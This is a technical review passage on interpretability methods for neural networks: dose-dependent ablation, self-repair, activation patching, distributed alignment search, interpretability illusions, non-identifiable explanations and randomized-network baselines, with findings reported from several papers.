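In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that an ablation has a dose. They asked four language models to judge pairs of statements, differing in a single fact, as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values and measured how the contributions of later parts of the network changed.

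They describe each value as a dose of the core neuron's normal signal. If the neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, and $m$ is the midpoint between them, then setting it to $v$ gives

$$\text{dose} = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between that value and its value on the partner statement, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose a core neuron is 8 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(0 − 6)/(8 − 4) = −3, so the ablation, which was meant to remove the signal, reverses it and makes it three times as strong. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the correct signal.

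The contribution $E$ of a later part is how much the margin between the right and wrong verdicts falls when that part takes the value it would have on the partner statement. It is positive if the part supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues found that

$$E(\text{dose}) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \text{dose},$$

where "own" and "gain" are constants for each part. (Strictly, "own" can differ slightly between true and false statements.) For one neuron in the model Mistral, own is about −0.39 and gain is about −0.40.

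| Dose to the core neurons | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.39 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.39 + 0.40 = +0.01 |

This neuron normally opposes the verdict, partly because it responds to the core signal, and it opposes the verdict less when that signal is weaker. Removing the signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. In an ordinary ablation study, this increase would count as compensation, although the neuron has not taken on a new role. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights.

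They report that 68 of the 81 later directions they tested followed the law. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which have a negative gain, and 16 were relays, which have a positive gain and pass the core signal on. The size of the gain tended to match how strongly the network's weights connected the two parts, so researchers can partly predict compensation before they ablate anything.

In the smallest GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads that the experiment could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were known backup heads. This fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal and responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. A counterweight can contribute to the right answer even before the core signal is removed. For example, if own is 1 and gain is −0.4, the removal raises the contribution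 from 0.6 to 1.

### One law, perhaps several mechanisms

A direction counted as following the law if its gain was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fitted its responses poorly. The researchers tested the straight-line fits separately, on doses of ½ and −½ that they had not used for fitting. The predictions were fairly good, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models, but interpolating between neighbouring measurements or fitting a simple curve gave better ones. The results therefore support a smooth, roughly linear response, though they do not show that a straight line is the right form. A smooth response is hard to reconcile with backups that suddenly switch on.

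The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond that range the response levels off, so the law would not cover the zero ablation in our example. The main experiments used one task and one word of output, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays could be quite different with other tasks, outputs or directions.

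Even if the law held everywhere, self-repair could still have several mechanisms, because the law describes how a part's contribution changes, not how the part produces it. For example, a head that suppresses the predicted word and a head that copies names can both have a negative gain. Normalisation may still play a role. It explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they warn that this figure does not carry over to experiments that delete a part. In Gong and colleagues' deletion experiment, the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation could not respond to the removal. The new result is good evidence that much apparent repair comes from connections that are active all along, but it does not overturn the earlier finding that these connections work in different ways.

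### A control for the size of the change

Self-repair can hide a part's importance. Ablation can also make a part's computation look important when almost any change at that point would do the same damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in an image classifier with six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks, which combine information from across the image in a different way from attention. They replaced each block's output with its mean and measured accuracy on 50,000 images.

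One attention block seemed to be the most important, because ablating it lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. Attention blocks also seemed to matter more than Mamba blocks in general, with an average loss of 0.49 points compared with 0.18.

As a control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the values within the change that each ablation made to the activations. The shuffled change had the same size and was applied at the same place, but it no longer matched what the block had computed. When they changed several blocks together, they used the same shuffle for every block in a stage of the network, so that changes that had reinforced each other still would.

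| Blocks changed | Loss from ablation (points) | Loss from shuffled change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The "most important" block | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Six attention blocks, one at a time, losses added up | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| Six attention blocks together | 20.6 | 7.8 |
| Six Mamba blocks, one at a time, losses added up | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Six Mamba blocks together | 3.9 | 1.8 |

For single blocks in MambaVision, the shuffled changes did about as much damage as the real ablations. The ranking of blocks therefore mostly shows where the network is sensitive to any change of that size. The control can detect a difference when there is one, as it did in DeiT-Small, a network with only attention blocks, where some real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled changes. Part of this contrast is because single ablations did so little damage in MambaVision. On a measure that compares the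 effect of a block's content with the total damage, where 0 means that the shuffled changes reproduce all the damage, MambaVision scored 0.20, Swin-T, another attention-only network, scored 0.24, and DeiT-Small scored 0.91.

The network evidently needs what the attention blocks compute, but it can cope with the loss of any one of them. Removing all six together hurt performance about seven times as much as the six separate removals combined, and far more than the shuffled changes did. Removing the attention blocks as a group also hurt performance more than removing the Mamba blocks. But the attention blocks always come later within each stage, so the experiment cannot show whether their type or their position is responsible.

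### What a large fall and a zero fall show

A large fall in the score when we replace a part's value shows that the score depends on the part not taking that replacement value. To conclude that the network needs the information in the part, we would want the score to fall even when the replacement is the constant that keeps it as high as possible, and to fall further than it does under a shuffled change of the same size. Even then, the information may not be the structure we have in mind, so we would also want the output to change as we would expect if the network had lost that structure.

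If removing a part doesn't lower the score, the network can do without that part on the tested inputs while everything else is working, but this doesn't show that the part is unused. It may be one side of an OR gate, later parts may have compensated for its loss, or it may be a backup that matters only when something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

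To solve this, they measure the effect of ablating each part before and after removing the main parts, and look for effects that grow. This method identified the eight known backups in GPT-2 with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method was therefore finding backups for the name movers, not heads that respond to any damage.

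A search for a backup can fail to find one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to process animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. When the researchers removed all of these connections and repeated the search, the connections they found this time could reproduce almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact backup, but a backup could still be spread over a large number of connections or be detectable only by a different kind of search.

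## Swapping activations between inputs to test for an algorithm

Ablation shows whether a network needs a part. To test what the part contributes, researchers can replace its activations with those it has on another input, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. A hypothesized algorithm predicts exactly which answer the network should give after the swap.

### A swap in a small sum

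Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we think that it first computes a + b and stores the result in some group of activations, L. Geiger and colleagues would test this as follows:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L, which should hold 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L with the saved activations and let the later layers compute from them.
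4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The correct answer for neither input is 12, so the network is unlikely to output it by accident. An output of 6 would mean that the later layers do not use L, and 15 would suggest that L holds the whole total. Both results occur in Geiger and colleagues' three-unit network. A probe can read a + b from the first unit, but swapping that unit's activation leaves the output at 6. Swapping the second unit's activation gives 15, so neither unit has the role of a + b in the algorithm.

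Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. It depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher tests. If the only possible answers are "is" and "are", and half of the pairs have head nouns that match in number, swaps that have no effect will score about 50%. Pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" are more informative, because the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer.

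### Causal abstraction

If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, and the same is true of the activations that are supposed to store c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail, but it correctly predicts the result of every intervention on its steps. In their later paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\text{network}_i)) = \text{Run}(\text{algorithm}_{\omega(i)}).$$

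Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. In the example, $i$ overwrites L, $\omega(i)$ sets a + b to 9, and the network and the algorithm both output 12. A language model has too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample and accept high accuracy.

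A step of the algorithm can correspond to several units. Part of one network in that paper checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. The first unit is 1 only for (1, 0) and the second is 1 only for (0, 1), so both are 0 when the inputs are equal. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0) and swap in activations from (0, 1). Swapping both units should not change the network's output, because the inputs are unequal in both cases. But if we swap only the first unit, both units are 0, which is the pattern for equal inputs. If we swap only the second, both are 1, a pattern that no input produces.

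In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used difficult artificial sentence pairs that a tree-shaped algorithm can judge correctly. A network based on BERT got 88% right, and a simpler network trained from random weights got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's tree, but revealed no such structure in the simpler one.

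### Learning what to swap

In a large network, a + b could be stored almost anywhere, and it may lie along a direction instead of in particular units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions.
2. For many pairs of inputs, swap the activations along the current directions and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.
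3. Adjust the directions to bring the two closer, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}})\,v,$$

where $p$ is the projection of each input's activations onto $v$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn the number of directions as well.

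The original paper found perfect alignments in both of its experiments, but one of them needed reinterpreting. The directions that seemed to store how two words are related in meaning could be broken down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score can therefore accurately measure the effect of a swap and still mislead us about what the network stores. The score is also weaker evidence when the search is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, researchers can align any algorithm with any network if they allow arbitrarily complicated mappings instead of directions.

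### Words and their roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks store a sentence as words paired with roles, such as subject and object. If a network only added up a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A tensor product representation, an idea from cognitive science, avoids this by multiplying each word's numbers by numbers for its role before adding. For example, if "cats" is 1, "dogs" is 2, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), then, leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 1).

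The researchers fitted an equation of this kind to a network's activations:

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ stands for a word, $r_i$ for its role and $\otimes$ for the multiplication, while $W$ and $b$ can stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then replaced the network's activations with the equation's result, and the network's answers changed little or not at all. They found such structure in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. They studied one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

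The roles in such an equation could also be positions, such as "second word", so a good fit alone does not show that a network follows sentence structure. Editing the activations can distinguish the two possibilities. If the activations record grammatical roles, turning "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" requires changing only the role of "clever", which moves from the subject to the object. If they record word order, "doctor", "helped" and the second "the" also need new positions. McCoy and colleagues changed only the role of "clever", and the network behaved as if it had read the second sentence.

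The researchers fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This suggests that the equation was not just memorising combinations of words and roles, as one with many adjustable numbers might. Together with the edit, this result is good evidence that the networks use representations built from words and roles. It does not show how a network works out which word is the subject, because the equation replaces that part of the computation.

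### When swaps at one position fail

A swap can fail even though the network uses the information. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B picks up a task from five examples in its prompt, such as "cat → CAT" for writing words in capitals. Probes at the end of the last example identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the prompt contained. But when the researchers replaced the activations at that position with those for a different task, the model never performed the new task, at any of the 28 layers.

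The result was very different when the researchers swapped activations at many positions at once. They copied activations from prompts that asked for capitals into prompts that asked the model to repeat a word.

| Positions swapped in layer 8 | Model performs the new task |
|---|---|
| The whole of every example | 96% |
| The outputs of every example | 94% |
| The inputs of every example | 0% |

Random activations and noise had no such effect, so general disturbance cannot explain the success. The earlier attempt probably failed because all five examples indicate the same task, so the four unaltered examples outweigh the altered one. Ablation would not have revealed this either, because overwriting the position at the end of the last example in a middle layer left accuracy at 100%.

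The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. When Cheng and Zhang swapped the outputs for all 56 pairs, the average was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Success also depended on the answer's format. The swap failed completely between writing a word in capitals and doing the same with a full stop at the end. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples' activations hold a template for the output rather than the abstract task. Another possible reason for the low average is that they copied in activations averaged over ten prompts, which may be unlike those for any single prompt.

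### The choice of the second input

Every swap involves two inputs, and the result can depend heavily on the second one. In a common design, researchers corrupt the prompt so that the model loses the right answer, restore one part's original activations, and measure how much of the answer returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{original score} - \text{corrupted score}}.$$

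In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to corrupt an input: adding random noise to the key words, and replacing them with similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the largest effect of patching was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. In the task with Mary and John, the two methods picked out different attention heads as important. With noise, a head that normally helps seemed to do harm on some measures. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network off-distribution and breaks its usual mechanisms.

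Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found an even larger difference. They studied a model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. Restoring the activations at the last position in layer 3 recovered 1% of the switch when noise had replaced the phrase, but 47% when common English words had replaced it. They attribute this difference to the next few layers still needing information from the other positions, where the noise left nothing usable. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at the three later layers they report.

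Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts, because each gives different information. For example, swapping activations between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" tests for grammatical number. If the second prompt is "The books on the shelf" instead, the swap can't test for number, because both subjects are plural and the verb should stay "are" regardless of where the network stores number.

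### Right answers from dormant pathways

Even a swap that produces exactly the predicted answer can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three units that outputs the number it receives. Suppose we run the network on 3 and swap in activations from a run on 7 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which weights the first two units equally.

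| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3 after the swap | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Unit 3 normally carries the number from the input to the output. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. When activations are swapped along the direction that combines units 1 and 2, the difference between the inputs in unit 1 activates unit 2. The output changes to 7, as it should if this direction stored the input, but unit 3 still holds 3. The direction's interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%.

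Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the smallest GPT-2 model on the task with Mary and John. They searched a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task, using distributed alignment search to look for the direction that stores which name comes first. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference was removed entirely.

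| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All of the layer's activations | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

If the learned direction were part of the normal mechanism, removing the disconnected part should have made little difference. The layer computes 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. This leaves many disconnected directions for the search to find. A direction learned in the running total between layers lost much less of its effect in a similar check. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the check and by 127.5% after it.

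Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most layers of this type that lie between two communicating parts of a network. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that sound explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases they found result from how they trained and evaluated the directions. The small network partly supports the first objection, because we could describe its activations in rotated coordinates in which the misleading direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

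### Activations that no input produces

After the swap in the small network, unit 2 had a value that no ordinary input gives it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps often push activations off-distribution. Suppose the normal values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first activation of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough swaps of single activations, this happens for any shape except a rectangle aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in real models under three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search.

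A shift leaves many conclusions intact if it has no effect on later layers, for example because they multiply it by zero. It is a problem if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts four patterns of activations into two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to one pattern changes its class, but only by switching on a unit that is 0 for all four original patterns. They also show that an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another, so they recommend testing swaps in several contexts.

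A partial remedy is to add a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps the swapped activations close to the average for ordinary inputs with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift away from ordinary activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Smaller shifts reduce the risk of activating a hidden pathway, but do not remove it.

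### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, we normally cannot tell which successful swaps worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the models chose the verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

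Each planted unit activates only when the activation along some direction exceeds its highest value on any benchmark sentence. The units therefore never affect the model's ordinary answers on the benchmark, but a swap can activate them. After each successful swap, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes are further from normal activations than genuine ones. For the choice of pronoun, the distance to the nearest normal activations had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to normal. A plausible reason is that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. For the choice of verb, the AUROC never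 exceeded 0.62.

Their own test looks at the later layers instead:

1. For each later neuron, record its normal range on ordinary sentences with the same answer.
2. Repeat the swap, but force every later neuron to stay within this range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, as a share of its typical preference.

Suppose a swap makes the score for "are" 4 points higher than the score for "is", but only 1 point higher when the neurons are kept within their usual range. If a typical lead is 3 points, the result is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside that range added as many points as a typical lead.

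The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. Those pathways were easy cases, because Liu and Chen had designed them to be detectable by this kind of test. In a harder version, the planted units influenced 128 existing neurons but kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual. The last column of the table gives results for a variant that first moves the later activations towards combinations seen on ordinary sentences.

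| Model | Choice | Distance from normal | Range test | Range test with combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Verb | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | Pronoun | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
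| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The variant helps in most cases, but for pronouns it does little better than guessing in GPT-2 and no better than guessing in Qwen. Liu and Chen consider this kind of pathway an unsolved problem.

Distributed alignment search was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on pronouns came mainly from those pathways. For verbs, the share of such successes ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. If an easier pathway exists, then, high interchange intervention accuracy is little evidence about the normal mechanism. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in the later layers cut the share for pronouns from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

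### How common the problem is in ordinary models

Liu and Chen also ran their range test on the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied on unusual activity for more than a typical lead. They then barred distributed alignment search from the directions it would normally find, which might have forced it to use hidden pathways. In the larger Pythia model, a mild version of this restriction still left 2,232 successes, and none relied on such activity. The genuine signal was probably spread over more directions than they had excluded.

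Qwen was an exception. Standard methods produced no suspicious cases, but about 30% of the restricted search's successes on verbs relied on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway to switch off. Forcing neurons back into range can also trigger self-repair, which makes the measurement less reliable.

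The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The test also covers only neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

The low rates also do not settle the dispute over dormant pathways. Liu and Chen swapped activations in the running total between layers, where Makelov and colleagues had already argued that misleading directions are less likely. The prediction that such directions are common is about activations inside a layer, which Liu and Chen did not swap.

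## When several structures fit the evidence equally well

Even if a swap works through the network's normal mechanism and produces exactly the answer that one algorithm predicts, a different algorithm may predict the same answer. An explanation is identifiable when the available evidence rules out every explanation of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, that differs from it on what the network does or where it does it.

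*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be identifiable. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet" cannot distinguish the rule "agree with the head noun" from "agree with the first noun". Researchers can test more revealing sentences or limit in advance which explanations they will consider. The other is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behavior. If those mechanisms agree on every sentence, testing more sentences won't help, and researchers need more targeted interventions.

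The paper illustrates this with an OR gate that takes signals from two units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers run on its own, here by setting everything else to zero.

| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

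All three circuits give the right output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, but setting each unit separately shows that only the circuit with both units matches the network. In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions will separate the candidates.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them try a huge number of explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

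The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms and looked for units that matched the steps. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 different matches in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

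Some of these explanations conflict less than the count suggests. If one unit passes its value to another, a step of an algorithm can match either unit, and both matches are correct. Running a circuit on its own is also a weak test, as the OR gate shows. But the two algorithms passed the stricter test of swapping activations, so weak tests don't fully explain the problem.

It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations in networks they trained on several logic tasks at once, and language models perform many tasks. But language models are also far larger than these networks, and in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

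### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm to particular units. Researchers can also use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap the number that should hold a step of the algorithm, then convert the list back into activations. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

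- We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

For example, suppose that the network from the earlier swap, which outputs a + b + c, never computes a + b. The activations for (1, 2, 3) are unique to that input, so a complicated enough map can use them to enter 3 in the list for a + b. If we replace that 3 with 9, the value c = 3 can still be recovered from the rest of the list, so the map can convert the list into activations that make the network output 12. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, so the swap succeeds, but only because the map did the addition.

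The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to learn one using Pythia language models and the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm first checks whether the names repeat in the same order or in reverse, then uses this to choose the right name. With nonlinear maps, they reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. However, accuracy was low on names that were not in the maps' training data.

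### Restricting the map to linear ones

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence supports this. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a step of an algorithm nonlinearly, although some small networks do store information that way. If a language model does too, linear maps could miss that information.

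Linear maps can also find steps that don't exist. Suppose one activation, *g*, is −1 after "The man" and 1 after "The woman", and has no effect on the verb. Another, *n*, is −1 after both phrases and makes the verb plural when positive. A linear map can keep *g* but replace *n* with *n* − *g*, which is 0 after "The man". If we then change *g* to 1, its value after "The woman", and leave *n* − *g* at 0, converting back gives *n* = 1, and the model outputs "are". It looks as if the model uses plural verbs after female subjects.

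Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that such maps exist whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs clearly enough and another that controls the output. They found a map from gender to verb number in Pythia-1B. This explanation is implausible because the model doesn't normally write "The woman are".

Their other example is more worrying because the algorithm gives the right answers. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one, since 7 + 4 is more than 9. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a separate step, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a step, but one using a slightly more flexible linear map found a candidate that seemed to work. Yet when Sutter and colleagues removed the two directions the map used, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to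 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. Self-repair could hide some of the effect, but this is good evidence that the model hardly needs those directions.

They also examined where ordinary inputs lay. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, inputs with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model outputs plural verbs. Checking where ordinary inputs lie is useful for any successful swap, but it requires more than the accuracy score researchers usually report.

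### Simple maps, and maps that only translate

Researchers could instead allow any map but weigh its accuracy against its complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. How complex the map must be therefore reflects something about what the model has learned. But no principle determines how much complexity an extra point of accuracy justifies. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, and neither selectivity nor description length settled it. Even linear maps, the simplest kind, sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they had partly learned the task.

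Another reply is that a map should only translate between the network and the algorithm, and leave the computing to the network. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate translating from computing. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Suppose a network checks the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "alike", the second pair must match too. A map can therefore compute the second pair's result from the first result and the final answer, even though the network never checks the second pair separately.

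In this case the map does one of the algorithm's steps. But a rotation also does some computation, since it takes weighted sums, so banning all computation in maps would rule out distributed alignment search too. Limiting how much a map may compute brings back the problem of weighing complexity.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very complicated map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets us control the output as the algorithm predicts. For a good explanation, they also want the algorithm to predict what the network will do on new kinds of input. The maps for random Pythia models fail this test when the names are new, but the same kind of map worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the choice of new inputs matters. The map from gender to verb number also worked on sentences outside its training set, so success on new sentences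 isn't enough to show that a map corresponds to a real step.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some where activity seemed to track the task. If we test 1,000 places and use a threshold that chance alone passes 5% of the time, about 50 places will pass even if none of them responds to the task.

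*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several patterns in its layers passed the usual 5% threshold, and a probe predicted whether reviews were positive better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. The probe can still pick up words such as "terrible", which are good clues to whether a review is positive, as with Hewitt and Liang's random layer.

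The paper therefore proposes testing findings against randomised networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole method on each copy, including any training of probes or maps.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

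$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such copies}}{B + 1}.$$

5. Treat the finding as more than an artefact only if *p* is small, for example below 0.05.

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 12 of 100 copies match it, *p* is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the finding is not statistically significant.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each.

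| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Locations of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are clearly better |

Every layer of BERT had easily beaten guessing at the first task, so the choice of baseline reverses the conclusion. The failed test doesn't rule out that BERT encodes sentiment, because its later layers outperformed the random ones by a growing margin, and a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

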